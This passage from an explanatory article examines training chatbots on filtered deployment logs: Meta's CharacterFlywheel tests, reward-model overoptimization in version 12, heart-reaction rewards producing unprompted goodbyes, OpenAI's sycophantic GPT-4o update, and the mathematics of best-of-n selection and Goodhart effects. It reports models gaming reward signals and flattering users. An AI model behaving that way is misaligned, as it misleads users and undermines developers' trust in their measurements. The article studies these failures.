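1. picks the most suitable model from a pool of candidates,
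2. generates k new responses with it,
3. scores all k with the reward model, and
4. adds the highest-scoring one to the training set if its score reaches a threshold τ.

This is best-of-n with a minimum score. The deployed model has 70 billion parameters, but the pool includes models with 405 billion, which Meta trained in parallel and did not deploy. The deployed model therefore learns from larger models' outputs as well as its own, which may account for some of its improvement.

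The developers rebuild the filtered dataset from the latest traffic for every version. They then fine-tune Llama 3.1 70B on it, together with filtered internal chats, safety data, examples of image generation and search, fixes for known failures, and Llama's own fine-tuning data. Next, they run a short stage of direct preference optimization, mainly for urgent safety and style fixes, followed by online reinforcement learning.

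Fine-tuning starts from Llama 3.1 each time, so a flaw in one version's behavior can't pass to the next through the model's parameters, but it can through the data. Users write their messages in response to the deployed version, and its replies remain in the conversation histories that become the next version's prompts. Recent models also produce the responses that annotators compare and the filter selects from.

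### What the A/B tests measured

Meta tested each new version against the current one for seven days, usually with 10% of traffic in each group. Engagement breadth is the average share of periods in which a user engaged. Engagement depth is the average amount of engagement among users who engaged at least once. The table shows the change in both measures for the eight public versions, with approximate 95% margins. It also shows the reward-model win rate, or how often the reward model scored the new version's response above the previous version's.

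| Version | Release | Breadth (%) | Depth (%) | Win rate, internal traffic (%) | Win rate, user traffic (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Aug 2024 | −0.4 ± 1.3 | +3.5 ± 4.4 | 49.7 | 52.2 |
| 9 | Sep 2024 | +1.7 ± 1.0 | +1.4 ± 4.5 | 59.4 | 53.6 |
| 10 | Sep 2024 | +2.1 ± 1.2 | +3.8 ± 3.5 | 65.8 | 63.7 |
| 11 | Oct 2024 | +4.5 ± 1.0 | +18.2 ± 2.5 | 63.7 | 66.5 |
| 12 | Nov 2024 | +0.05 ± 0.4 | −2.9 ± 2.7 | 43.7 | 70.7 |
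| 13 | Jan 2025 | +2.1 ± 0.6 | +19.4 ± 2.3 | 57.3 | 58.8 |
| 14 | Feb 2025 | +8.8 ± 2.4 | +11.2 ± 3.9 | 57.3 | 68.1 |
| 15 | Mar 2025 | +0.4 ± 0.5 | +5.0 ± 1.0 | 50.3 | 55.7 |

Nie and colleagues say that seven of the eight versions improved both measures. By their own figures, breadth fell slightly in version 8, though well within the margin. Breadth and depth each rose by more than the margin in five versions.

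It is hard to say how much of this came from the filter. Version 9 introduced images on request, and version 10 let the model add images unprompted. Nie and colleagues attribute a 1.7% gain in breadth to the first change and a 2.1% gain to the second combined with other improvements. Together, these account for the whole gain in breadth in those two versions. In separate tests of the reinforcement learning stage, using prompts from the latest model's traffic instead of earlier versions' traffic raised depth by 10.6% and breadth by 1.6%, and replacing an online form of direct preference optimization with GRPO raised breadth by 1.5%. None of these tests removed only the filtered data.

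Before launch, the developers could compare the reward model's estimates with human preferences. Annotators preferred each version to the one before it in 50.2% to 52.5% of comparisons, while the reward model's estimates ranged from 53.6% to 57.6%. The reward model overestimated the improvement for all six pairs of versions.

The model also became better at staying in character. Between versions 2 and 8, the share of responses that broke the character's instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8%. But the model got worse at other tasks. Version 7 scored 50.5% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 68.0% for Llama 3.1 70B, and 66.6% on a programming benchmark, compared with 86.0% for Llama. By version 14, the mathematics score had recovered to 58.7%, but the programming score had dropped to 55.8%.

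### Problems that came from the traffic

For reinforcement learning, the developers wanted prompts that were difficult for the model, so they first selected the ones with the lowest average scores. This gave them four times too many roleplay and romantic prompts. Long conversations received lower scores whatever the quality of the response, so the method was partly selecting for length. This effect is an example of the constant c(x). If the developers had used the same scores to keep the best logged replies, they would probably have kept too little roleplay.

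They switched to choosing prompts whose responses varied most in score. This avoids the problem because adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt doesn't change their variance. But measuring variance requires several responses per prompt, which a log doesn't contain. A prompt can also have a high variance because the reward model scores its responses erratically.

In another experiment, the developers removed all emojis from the text before the reward model scored it, so that the reward model couldn't favour them directly. The average number of emojis per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of reinforcement learning. Nie and colleagues concluded that the model was copying the style of earlier turns in the conversation and amplifying it. This matters for any developer who trains on logs, because the earlier turns include the deployed model's own replies. However, the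 experiment doesn't rule out that the reward model might favour cheerful wording, which tends to come with emojis. The developers now clean up the prompts and also compare the style of accepted and rejected responses to see when the filter is selecting for a superficial feature.

The reward models also became outdated quickly. The developers collected comparisons in batches and tested each reward model on all of them, including batches collected after its training data. The table shows how often each model agreed with annotators who were judging the last response in an existing conversation.

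| Reward model trained on data up to | Sep 2024 batch | Oct 2024 batch | Nov 2024 batch | Dec 2024 batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| October 2024 | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November 2024 | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December 2024 | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

Reward-model accuracy fell by about 10 to 17 percentage points on the next batch and recovered once that batch was added to the training data. When annotators chatted with the language model live, the September reward model scored 60.8% on its own batch but only about chance, 50.0% to 51.3%, on the later ones.

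Disagreement among people explains some of the low figures. In a separate test, three annotators judged each pair. On pairs where all three agreed, training raised a reward model's accuracy from 66.8% to about 71%. When the test used one randomly chosen annotator's answer, accuracy stayed near 59% or 60% with or without training. But disagreement should affect every batch, so it doesn't explain why accuracy fell so sharply on new batches. A developer who filters this month's outputs with last month's reward model may be selecting them much less accurately than the model's test results suggest.

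### Version 12

Version 12, released in November 2024, had the highest reward-model win rate of any version on user traffic, at 70.7%. On internal traffic, which comes from Meta's own testers and contractors, its win rate was only 43.7%, meaning the reward model scored the older version higher more often than not. In the A/B test, breadth barely changed (+0.05%) and depth fell by 2.9%, a decline that is only just statistically significant given the margin of 2.7 points. Version 11, by contrast, had raised depth by 18.2%.

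Nie and colleagues attribute the failure to overoptimization. Training had pushed the model towards responses that the reward model scored highly but could not score reliably. For later versions, they want the reward-model win rate to stay below 65%, ideally around 60%, and they treat a large gap between the internal and user figures as a warning.

The evidence for the 65% limit is thin. Nie and colleagues say that versions 13 to 15 kept to it, but version 14 had a win rate of 68.1% on user traffic and produced the largest gain in breadth of all. Version 11 also exceeded the limit, at 66.5%, and did very well. Their passage on rejection sampling gives the limit as 70%. The gap between the two win rates more clearly separates version 12, the only failure, from the others. It was 27 points for version 12, and the next largest was 11 points, for version 14. But any such rule is a guess when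 it is based on one failure.

Version 12 also doesn't show how much damage the filter alone would have done, because the failure arose in the reinforcement learning stage. In that stage, the model can move step by step towards whatever the reward model overrates, while filtering can only pick from responses the candidate models have already produced. The same reward-model errors could affect both stages.

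The verdict on version 12 also depends on treating engagement as the goal. People may use a chatbot more because they enjoy it, because it helps them, because it provokes them, or because they find it hard to stop, and a seven-day test can't show which. An earlier experiment with Meta's BlenderBot chatbot showed that the difference can matter. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers on logged conversations to predict how users would react, then used each classifier to pick the best of 20 candidate responses.

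Pang and colleagues used classifiers only to choose which chatbot response to show, and did not train the chatbot on the results. Picking the response most likely to get any reply raised the share of controversial responses from 17% to 24.5%, and the share of unfriendly ones from 9% to 12.5%. Human judges did not prefer these responses to the original chatbot's. Picking the response most likely to get a joyful reply of at least five words cut controversial responses to 8.5%, and human judges did prefer those. Both classifiers came from the same logs, so the results differed because the classifiers predicted different user reactions.

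### Reward models trained on user reactions

A developer can also train a reward model directly on what users do, without annotators. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used the heart reactions that people leave on about 0.1% of messages from Meta's AI assistant. The developers chose hearts because they were plentiful enough at Meta's scale, had a clear meaning, and correlated with users returning in their second week. They trained a classifier on a million logged messages, a tenth of them with hearts, to predict whether a message would receive one.

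Such a classifier has no arbitrary constant, because it learns from yes-or-no outcomes and shifting its scores for one prompt would make its predictions worse. But the differences it learns between prompts are in how often people react, which can differ from how good the replies are. Hearts were most common in emotional conversations, recommendations and personal writing. A developer who used this classifier to filter a whole log would keep mostly replies from those conversations, however well the assistant had answered other questions.

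Han and colleagues avoided this by generating four new responses to each prompt and training the model on the best one. They combined the heart classifier with separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, and limited how far the model could move from the base model. Their method is much closer to rejection-sampling fine-tuning than Meta's reinforcement learning on version 12 was, although it made thousands of small updates instead of a few large rounds. They trained three models that differed only in the weight given to hearts, and tested each on at least a million prompts.

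| Weight on hearts | Change in heart reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase amounts to 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages. Goodbyes increased because users often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely to get one. The model with the highest weight began to say goodbye repeatedly to users who had given no sign of leaving, and both of the models trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions. Best-of-4 is a fairly mild filter, but using it repeatedly was enough for the model to learn this shared error.

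Testing the classifier in advance would not have revealed the problem. Across ten earlier versions of the assistant, the classifier's average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in real heart reactions, but none of those versions had been trained on hearts. The classifier also couldn't reliably distinguish true answers from false ones, and it gave low scores to justified refusals because people seldom give a refusal a heart.

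CharacterFlywheel trained similar classifiers and found related problems. Users tended to give a thumbs-up to the final answer rather than to a clarifying question, so the classifier favoured long answers over questions. They also gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common. The ratio of positive to negative reactions differed between types of conversation, such as romantic roleplay and image requests, so a classifier could do well by recognizing the type without judging the response. The classifier also gave too much weight to how satisfied the user had seemed before the response.

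Nie and colleagues tried five kinds of user reaction and kept two, the thumbs-up and whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes. They used these only as additional scores for ranking candidates in rejection sampling, and judged them unsuitable for direct use in reinforcement learning. Ranking responses to the same conversation cancels biases from the type of conversation or the user's earlier mood, but not the bias towards long or flattering answers.

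### Other ways to use the same logs

Users' written replies contain more information than a thumbs-up, and several methods use them. *WILDFEEDBACK* (Shi, Wang et al., 2024) used GPT-4 to search 148,715 public ChatGPT conversations for signs that the user was satisfied or dissatisfied, and found some in about 12.8%. GPT-4 summarized what each of these users wanted, and a model wrote a new response to match, which gave 20,281 pairs of better and worse responses. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu et al., 2025) found that 26.5% of user messages in a larger set of such conversations retried an earlier request with some feedback. The model rewrote its failed reply using that feedback. For other prompts, it generated 64 new responses, which were ranked by a reward model that also took into account a summary of the user's past preferences. Training on pairs of better and worse responses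 worked better than fine-tuning on the better ones alone. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter et al., 2026) does not use a reward model. It shows the model the user's next message and recalculates how likely the model would have been to write each token of its original reply. Training then lowers the probability of the tokens that became less likely and raises the probability of the others. After training on 14,000 conversations, an 8-billion-parameter model improved from 49.3% to 51.9% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of how well models follow instructions. A 4-billion-parameter model improved from 37.9% to 46.1% but got slightly worse on hard mathematics and programming prompts.

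All these methods still learn from what users approve of, which can differ from what is good for those users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a case at a much larger scale. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. The update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal in reinforcement learning. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. None of OpenAI's release tests measured sycophancy. The automated tests looked good, and users in a small A/B test liked the new model. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive user results. It began withdrawing the update three days after completing the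 release.

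## What one round of selection does to true quality

Deployed systems change in many ways between versions, so their records can't isolate a filter's effect on true quality. The effect of a single round is simple enough to work out on paper, given some assumptions about the reward model's errors. It depends on how far the filter shifts the distribution of outputs and how much of that shift raises true quality rather than the reward model's error.

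### How strong each filter is

Keeping a fraction q of the outputs applies ln(1/q) nats of selection, whether the developer uses a threshold or a top-fraction rule. Each halving of q adds 0.69 nats.

Best-of-n is gentler than keeping the top 1/n of outputs, because sometimes all n draws are poor. With four draws, for example, there is a 32% chance that none comes from the model's top quarter. To find the strength of best-of-n, give each response a rank u, the fraction of the model's responses to that prompt with lower scores. A single draw is equally likely to have any rank from 0 to 1. The best of n draws ranks below u only if all n of them do, which has probability u^n. Differentiating gives n × u^(n−1), the factor by which best-of-n makes a response of rank u more common. The average logarithm of this factor is

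KL = ln n + (n − 1) × (average of ln u) = ln n − (n − 1)/n

because ln u averages −1/n for the best of n draws.

The table compares best-of-n with keeping the top 1/n. Each gain is the increase in average score, in standard deviations, if scores are normally distributed.

| n | Best-of-n: KL (nats) | Best-of-n: gain | Top 1/n: KL (nats) | Top 1/n: gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.03 | 1.39 | 1.27 |
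| 16 | 1.84 | 1.77 | 2.77 | 1.97 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 2.34 | 4.16 | 2.51 |
| 1,024 | 5.93 | 3.25 | 6.93 | 3.37 |

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) showed that the best-of-n formula for KL divergence, which researchers had long treated as exact, is only an upper bound, because a language model can produce the same response twice. In the paper's example, a model gives two answers equally often, and the reward model prefers one of them. Best-of-4 then returns the preferred answer 15 times in 16, so the divergence is 0.46 nats, while the formula gives 0.64. The preferred answer can't become more than twice as common however large n is, so the divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, whereas the formula gives 5.93 for n = 1,024.

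The formula overstates the divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the model's most likely response. If no response has a probability above one in a million, the error for n = 16 is less than 0.0005 nats. The formula is therefore accurate for long chat replies with moderate n, but it can be badly wrong for yes-or-no answers.

All these figures describe the kept data, and the fine-tuned model may move a different distance because it copies that data imperfectly.

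### How much of the gain is real

Suppose that each score is the sum of three independent, normally distributed parts:

score = true quality + shared error + text error

Shared error affects a whole kind of output, such as when a reward model overrates flattery. Text error depends on the exact wording of one reply, so a different reply of the same kind would not get the same bonus. If the variances are 1 for quality, 0.25 for shared error and 0.75 for text error, the score has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.41.

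Keeping the top tenth of a normal distribution raises the average by 1.755 standard deviations, or 2.48 points here. This gain is split among the three parts in proportion to their variances, which extends a rule that Gao and colleagues proved for quality plus a single error term. The last column of the table shows how much the new model would gain on new prompts if fine-tuning transferred everything general about the kept replies.

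| Part of the score | Variance | Gain in the kept replies | Gain in new replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| True quality | 1.00 | 1.24 | 1.24 |
| Shared error | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Text error | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0 |
| Score | 2.00 | 2.48 | 1.55 |

The 0.93 points of text error disappear after training, because the filter picked replies whose wording the reward model happened to overrate, and the new model writes different replies. The new replies therefore score 0.93 points lower on average than the training data, even though training worked perfectly. The real gain in quality may also be below 1.24, because some kept replies were good by luck. For instance, training on a correct guess does not teach a model to guess correctly next time.

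The 0.31 points of shared error are harder to notice, because the new model has learned to flatter and the same reward model overrates its flattery on new prompts too. This error makes up a fifth of the 1.55 points that remain, and scoring more replies with the same reward model can't reveal it.

Removing the text error would make the filter select more strongly for both quality and flattery. Keeping the top tenth would then raise quality by 1.57 points and shared error by 0.39, still a ratio of four to one. Reducing noise in a reward model therefore increases the quality gained in each round without making the selection any less biased.

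A stricter filter doesn't change the proportions either. Keeping the top hundredth raises the score by 3.77 points, and half of that is still quality. In this model, more selection always gives more quality, with diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, give a short proof of how fast the returns diminish. If the base model's values follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, then moving K nats away from it changes their average by at most K/t + tσ²/2 for any positive t. Choosing the best t gives

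gain ≤ σ × √(2K)

Quadrupling the KL divergence doubles the maximum gain. Keeping the top tenth of outputs produces a KL divergence of 2.30 nats, which limits the gain to 2.15 standard deviations. The actual gain is 1.755 standard deviations.

### The overoptimization curve

In 2022, Gao and colleagues were the first to measure carefully how quality changes as selection increases. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" standard. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as better. They set aside a tenth of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. Then they applied best-of-n with the small models' scores and checked the gold scores of the selected responses.

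Gold scores rose at first and then fell, while the small models' scores kept rising. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues found that the gain in gold score closely followed

R = d × (a − b × d)

where a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. They chose this formula using results up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats.

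The first term, a × d, grows with the square root of the KL divergence, as expected from the normal case. The second term subtracts an amount proportional to the KL divergence, so it eventually outweighs the first. The gain peaks at a²/(4b) when d = a/(2b), and returns to zero at twice that d, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak.

With the invented values a = 1 and b = 0.25, the gain reaches its peak of 1.00 at 4 nats, or n of about 147. It is 0.64 at n = 4, 0.90 at n = 16, 0.99 at n = 64 and 0.95 at n = 1,024. Most of the gain comes at small n, and the curve is nearly flat around its peak. A developer who used best-of-16 would get about 90% of the possible gain and stay well short of the decline. With a less accurate reward model, the peak would be lower and come at a smaller n.

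For best-of-n, a increased and b decreased smoothly with reward model size, so Gao and colleagues could predict the height of the peak from that size. More training data also helped, although less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Repeating the same 2,000 comparisons four times did not help, but training once on 8,000 different ones did.

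A language model with 6 billion parameters started with better answers than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from selection, but true quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both. A developer who moves to a larger language model therefore can't assume that it is safe to optimize further against the same reward model.

The curve can be irregular for a single prompt and is smooth only when averaged over many. One of the paper's examples is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 10, the answer that scored highest on the small reward model was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With n = 100, it was a description of a tornado, with a gold score of −0.34. With n = 30,000, it was an answer about potholes, with a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's. The pothole answer's score also shows that the gold model makes mistakes, and this experiment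 can't measure errors that the gold model and the small models share.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) describes four ways true quality can change as n increases in best-of-n: it can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. It changes direction at most once if the average quality of outputs at each score changes direction at most once as the score rises. The paper states that the limit of one change holds for any measure of quality, but it needs this condition or another like it. If outputs alternate between better and worse at higher and higher scores, quality under best-of-n can also rise and fall repeatedly. A developer who sees quality fall at n = 64 can therefore be fairly confident, but not certain, that it will keep falling.

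### How many comparisons a given amount of selection needs

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean formula for the effect of training data. Aouad and colleagues returned to this question in September 2026. Their theory treats each response's quality as a separate draw from a normal distribution. A reward model trained on M comparisons has evidence about at most 2M responses. If only a fraction p of those are possible answers to a given prompt, then the developer is choosing the best of about 2pM candidates. Everything else is a blind guess. This gives a second limit on the gain, alongside the one from KL divergence:

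gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

Stricter selection can raise quality further while K is smaller than the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Beyond that point, there is no reliable signal for further selection, so the amount of selection worth applying grows with that logarithm.

Ten times as many comparisons raise the limit by about 2.3 nats, which is equivalent to making the filter ten times as strict. This is the optimistic reading, because the method Aouad and colleagues use to show that such gains are achievable depends on the square root of M. It guarantees only about half of those nats, equivalent to a filter roughly three times as strict. Developers also can't use the theory to choose a starting keep rate, because nobody knows p for a real service.

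Their experiment used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They then generated 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached with each reward model. For the smallest reward model, a straight line in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for a line in √M and 57.1% for a line in M. The pattern persisted when they added noise that reversed 33.6% of the labels.

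The evidence for this exact formula is weaker than for slow growth in general. For the smallest model, a line in ln M explained 99.0% of the variation, and the statistical test could not distinguish it from one in √(ln M). With noisy labels, ln M fitted that model's results slightly better than √(ln M) did. The fits also concern the height of the peak, while the rule for how much selection to apply comes from the theory, which assumes that quality is normally distributed. Gold scores for the four prompts examined had a longer tail of bad responses than a normal distribution.

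Collecting more comparisons of the same kind is a slow way to make very strict filters safe, because √(ln M) rises by only 40% as the number of comparisons, M, grows from 600 to 300,000.

### When rare errors decide the outcome

The normal model in the three-part split never produces a decline in true quality, so at least one of its assumptions must be wrong for the reward models that Gao and colleagues tested. Inaccuracy alone does not explain the decline, since adding a constant to every score can make the scores inaccurate without changing the ranking. As *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) argues, the decline depends on how the errors relate to the outputs that selection favours.

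One possible cause is a few very large errors. A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Suppose quality is normal with a variance of 1, and an independent error exceeds x with probability 1/(1 + x)³. The table shows how quality changes as the threshold on their sum rises.

| Score threshold | Keep rate | Selection (nats) | Gain in true quality |
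|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.5% | 2.4 | 1.28 |
| 5 | 0.56% | 5.2 | 0.58 |
| 20 | 0.011% | 9.1 | 0.14 |

A reply can score 2 by being good, but almost no reply is good enough to score 20, so nearly every reply above a threshold of 20 is an ordinary one with a huge error in its score. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that when the error is independent of quality and its tail is sufficiently heavier, the gain in quality over unfiltered replies shrinks to zero as the threshold rises.

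Heavy tails can also let the average score rise a lot while the model's replies hardly change. In the same example, errors above 10,000 occur about once in a trillion replies. If training raised their frequency to one in a thousand, the average score would rise by more than 10 points, but the KL divergence would be only 0.02 nats. The other 999 replies in every thousand would be the same as before, so quality would hardly change. Kwa and colleagues proved that for any heavy-tailed score, some model achieves an arbitrarily high average at an arbitrarily small KL divergence, so a limit on KL divergence can't rule out this failure.

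A filter is less exposed to this failure, because a log of a million replies would almost certainly not contain an error that occurs once in a trillion. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that the average score under best-of-n grows no faster than a power of ln n if the chance of a score above x falls at least as fast as exp(−x^θ), up to constants, for some positive θ. This covers many heavy tails, but not the power law in the table. It also bounds only the score, so the gain in quality can still shrink towards zero.

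Selection is safe if errors have light tails and are independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues proved that when the error's tail falls faster than any exponential, as a normal distribution's does, and quality has no upper limit, stricter thresholds raise quality without limit. More generally, according to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), selection stays useful when quality has the heavier tail, but becomes useless and then harmful as the error's tail grows heavier relative to quality's.

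Kwa and colleagues also used Starling 7B, an open reward model, to score 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model, and the scores were close to normally distributed. They then searched for token sequences with extreme scores. A model that produced the highest-scoring sequence they found 1% of the time would diverge from the base model by about 13 nats and raise its average score by less than 0.03 points. These results suggest that the reward model's errors are light-tailed, although the search covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences.

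Yet quality fell in the experiments by Gao and colleagues. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors depend on quality, so the guarantee for light tails doesn't apply. For example, a reward model might give correct answers normally distributed scores with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and wrong answers normally distributed scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. If half of all answers are correct, keeping those that score above 1 gives a training set that is 62% correct. Raising the threshold to 2 lowers this to 50%, and raising it to 4 lowers it to 6%, because wrong answers' scores vary more and so make up most of the extremely high scores. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) analyses this competition between the upper tails of correct and wrong answers, and confirms that it can produce overoptimization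 with normally distributed scores.

Selection can lower true quality when the reward model's error depends on that quality. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) constructs a case in which the error tends to be largest where quality is lowest, so the worst outputs get the highest scores. This could plausibly happen with chat replies if the least informative ones also contain the most flattery. A developer therefore needs to know whether errors are larger among bad replies than among good ones, which a reward model's overall accuracy does not show.

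### A limit on unmeasured harm

*New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), presents the quantilizer, an idea from its researcher Jessica Taylor. A quantilizer picks an action at random from the top-scoring fraction q of a trusted distribution, instead of taking the action with the highest score. Taylor showed that, whatever errors the score has, the expected amount of any harm it leaves out is at most 1/q times that of the original distribution.

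The proof takes one line. Filtering makes no output more than 1/q times as common, so if c(y) is the cost of output y and is never negative,

average cost after filtering = sum of p_kept(y) × c(y) ≤ sum of (p(y)/q) × c(y) = (average cost before) / q

Suppose one logged reply in 10,000 reveals private information. If the developer keeps the top-scoring tenth, at most one kept reply in 1,000 does so, even if the reward model gives such replies the highest scores. Keeping only the top hundredth could raise the rate to one in 100.

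The same argument gives a factor of n for best-of-n, since n × u^(n−1) never exceeds n. Best-of-16 and keeping the top sixteenth therefore have the same worst case, but keeping the top sixteenth raises the average score by 1.97 standard deviations instead of 1.77. This agrees with Taylor's result that a quantilizer achieves the highest expected score of any method with the same guarantee. The advantage is less clear on real traffic, because a top-fraction rule may select easy prompts instead of good replies.

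Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, implemented a quantilizer this way, by deleting the low-scoring outputs and imitating the rest. Carey also explained that the guarantee covers harms but fails if the score also leaves out large benefits. Suppose half of all replies have an unmeasured benefit of 10 and the other half an unmeasured harm of 10. The average is zero, so the original distribution looks harmless, but a filter that happens to keep only the harmful half brings the average to −10. The guarantee also depends on the base model, because multiplying a risk by ten is acceptable only if the risk was small to begin with. Finally, the guarantee applies only to the outputs kept in one round. A model fine-tuned on them may generalize beyond them, and a second round can multiply the harm again.

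Carey tested the method on three simulated tasks, using human demonstrations and a deliberately flawed score. In one task, the score rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, when the real aim was to travel far without falling. Reinforcement learning exploited the flaw in all three tasks, and imitating the top-scoring demonstrations gave better true performance than reinforcement learning each time. But filtering clearly beat imitating all the demonstrations only with the hopping robot, and only when Carey kept the top 1%. It did somewhat worse on the other two tasks, including a pinball game, the only task where the guarantee applied.

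## How selection adds up over several rounds

Developers usually apply a mild filter, such as best-of-4 or keeping the top tenth, and repeat it after each retraining, rather than making one severe cut. If we assume, for simplicity, that fine-tuning reproduces the filtered distribution exactly and that the reward model never changes, the filter's strength multiplies from round to round. T rounds of best-of-n have the same effect as one round of best-of-n^T, and keeping the top fraction q for T rounds has the same effect as keeping the top q^T once.

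### Why the rounds multiply

If fine-tuning exactly reproduces the distribution of selected replies, two rounds of best-of-4 give the same result as one round of best-of-16. Suppose we draw 16 replies from the base model, split them into four groups of four, and keep the highest-scoring reply from each group. The four selected replies are equivalent to four samples from the model after one round of best-of-4. The second round selects the best of these four, which is also the best of the original 16.

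For the general proof, let u again be a reply's rank among the base model's replies to that prompt, so that the best of n replies ranks below u with probability u^n. If fine-tuning reproduces the best-of-n distribution exactly, a single reply from the new model also ranks below u with probability u^n, and the best of n new replies ranks below u with probability (u^n)^n, or u^(n²). After T rounds the probability is u^(n^T), the same as for the best of n^T replies from the base model. The proof holds only if the reward model is fixed, because otherwise the order of the replies could change between rounds.

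Under the top-fraction rule, a model trained for one round gives only the base model's top fraction q of replies, in their original proportions. A second round keeps the top fraction q of those, which is the base model's top q². Keeping one reply in ten for three rounds is therefore the same as keeping the base model's top one in a thousand.

With the top-fraction rule, each round adds ln(1/q) nats to the KL divergence from the base model. For best-of-n, substituting n^T into the one-round formula gives

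KL after T rounds = T ln n − 1 + 1/n^T

The first round of best-of-4 moves the model 0.64 nats from the base model, and each later round adds between 1.20 and 1.39 nats to that distance. A developer who compares each version only with its predecessor would miss the larger increases, because each version is 0.64 nats from the one before it. Over six rounds those steps add up to 3.8 nats, but the final model is 7.3 nats from the base model.

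Repetition also makes extreme selection possible with far fewer replies. Six rounds of best-of-4 take 24 replies per prompt, while the equivalent single round, best-of-4,096, takes 4,096. But the limit on how much unmeasured harm can increase also multiplies with each round. Keeping the top tenth of replies once can make a harmful kind of reply at most ten times as common, while doing so for three rounds can make it up to a thousand times as common.

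*BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024), from Google DeepMind, states the best-of-n result and builds a training method on it. The method, best-of-n distillation, trains a model to produce in one draw the kind of reply that best-of-n would select from n draws. The iterative version uses a small n. It trains the model towards the best-of-n replies of a second copy, called the anchor, then updates the anchor to match the trained model and repeats. Half of the training loss is ordinary fine-tuning on the winning replies, and the other half is a policy-gradient term that favours replies that rank highly among the anchor's.

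An experiment on a summarization task compared iterative runs with n = 2 and n = 4, updating the anchor every 1,000 steps, with runs that had a single target of best-of-4, best-of-8 or best-of-16. In the single-target runs, the score rose and then levelled off, sooner when N was smaller. In the iterative runs, it kept rising, and rose faster with n = 4 than with n = 2. At the same KL divergence from the starting model, both kinds of run reached essentially the same rank. This agrees with the theory, in which repetition takes the model further along the same path. But the experiment measured only scores and ranks, not whether the later summaries were actually better.

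### Best-of-4 for six rounds

The overoptimization curve for a single round gives a rough idea of how the true quality might change. The table uses the same invented values as before, so the quality gained is d − 0.25d², where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the base model. The score column assumes normally distributed scores.

| Round | Equivalent single round | KL from base (nats) | Gain in score (standard deviations) | Gain in true quality |
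|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | best-of-4 | 0.64 | 1.03 | 0.64 |
| 2 | best-of-16 | 1.84 | 1.77 | 0.90 |
| 3 | best-of-64 | 3.17 | 2.34 | 0.99 |
| 4 | best-of-256 | 4.55 | 2.83 | 1.00 |
| 5 | best-of-1,024 | 5.93 | 3.25 | 0.95 |
| 6 | best-of-4,096 | 7.32 | 3.63 | 0.88 |

The first two rounds provide 90% of the possible gain in quality. Quality barely changes between rounds 3 and 4, then starts to fall, and by round 6 it is lower than it was after round 2. You couldn't detect this decline from the reward-model score, which rises by 0.42 standard deviations in round 5, not much less than the 0.49 in round 4. If the same curve continued, the model would be worse than the base model by round 13.

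A developer who used best-of-16 would move along the same curve in bigger steps, with total quality gains of 0.90, 1.00 and 0.88 after the first, second and third rounds. The peak is no lower, but the developer has fewer versions to choose from and fewer chances to stop before quality falls.

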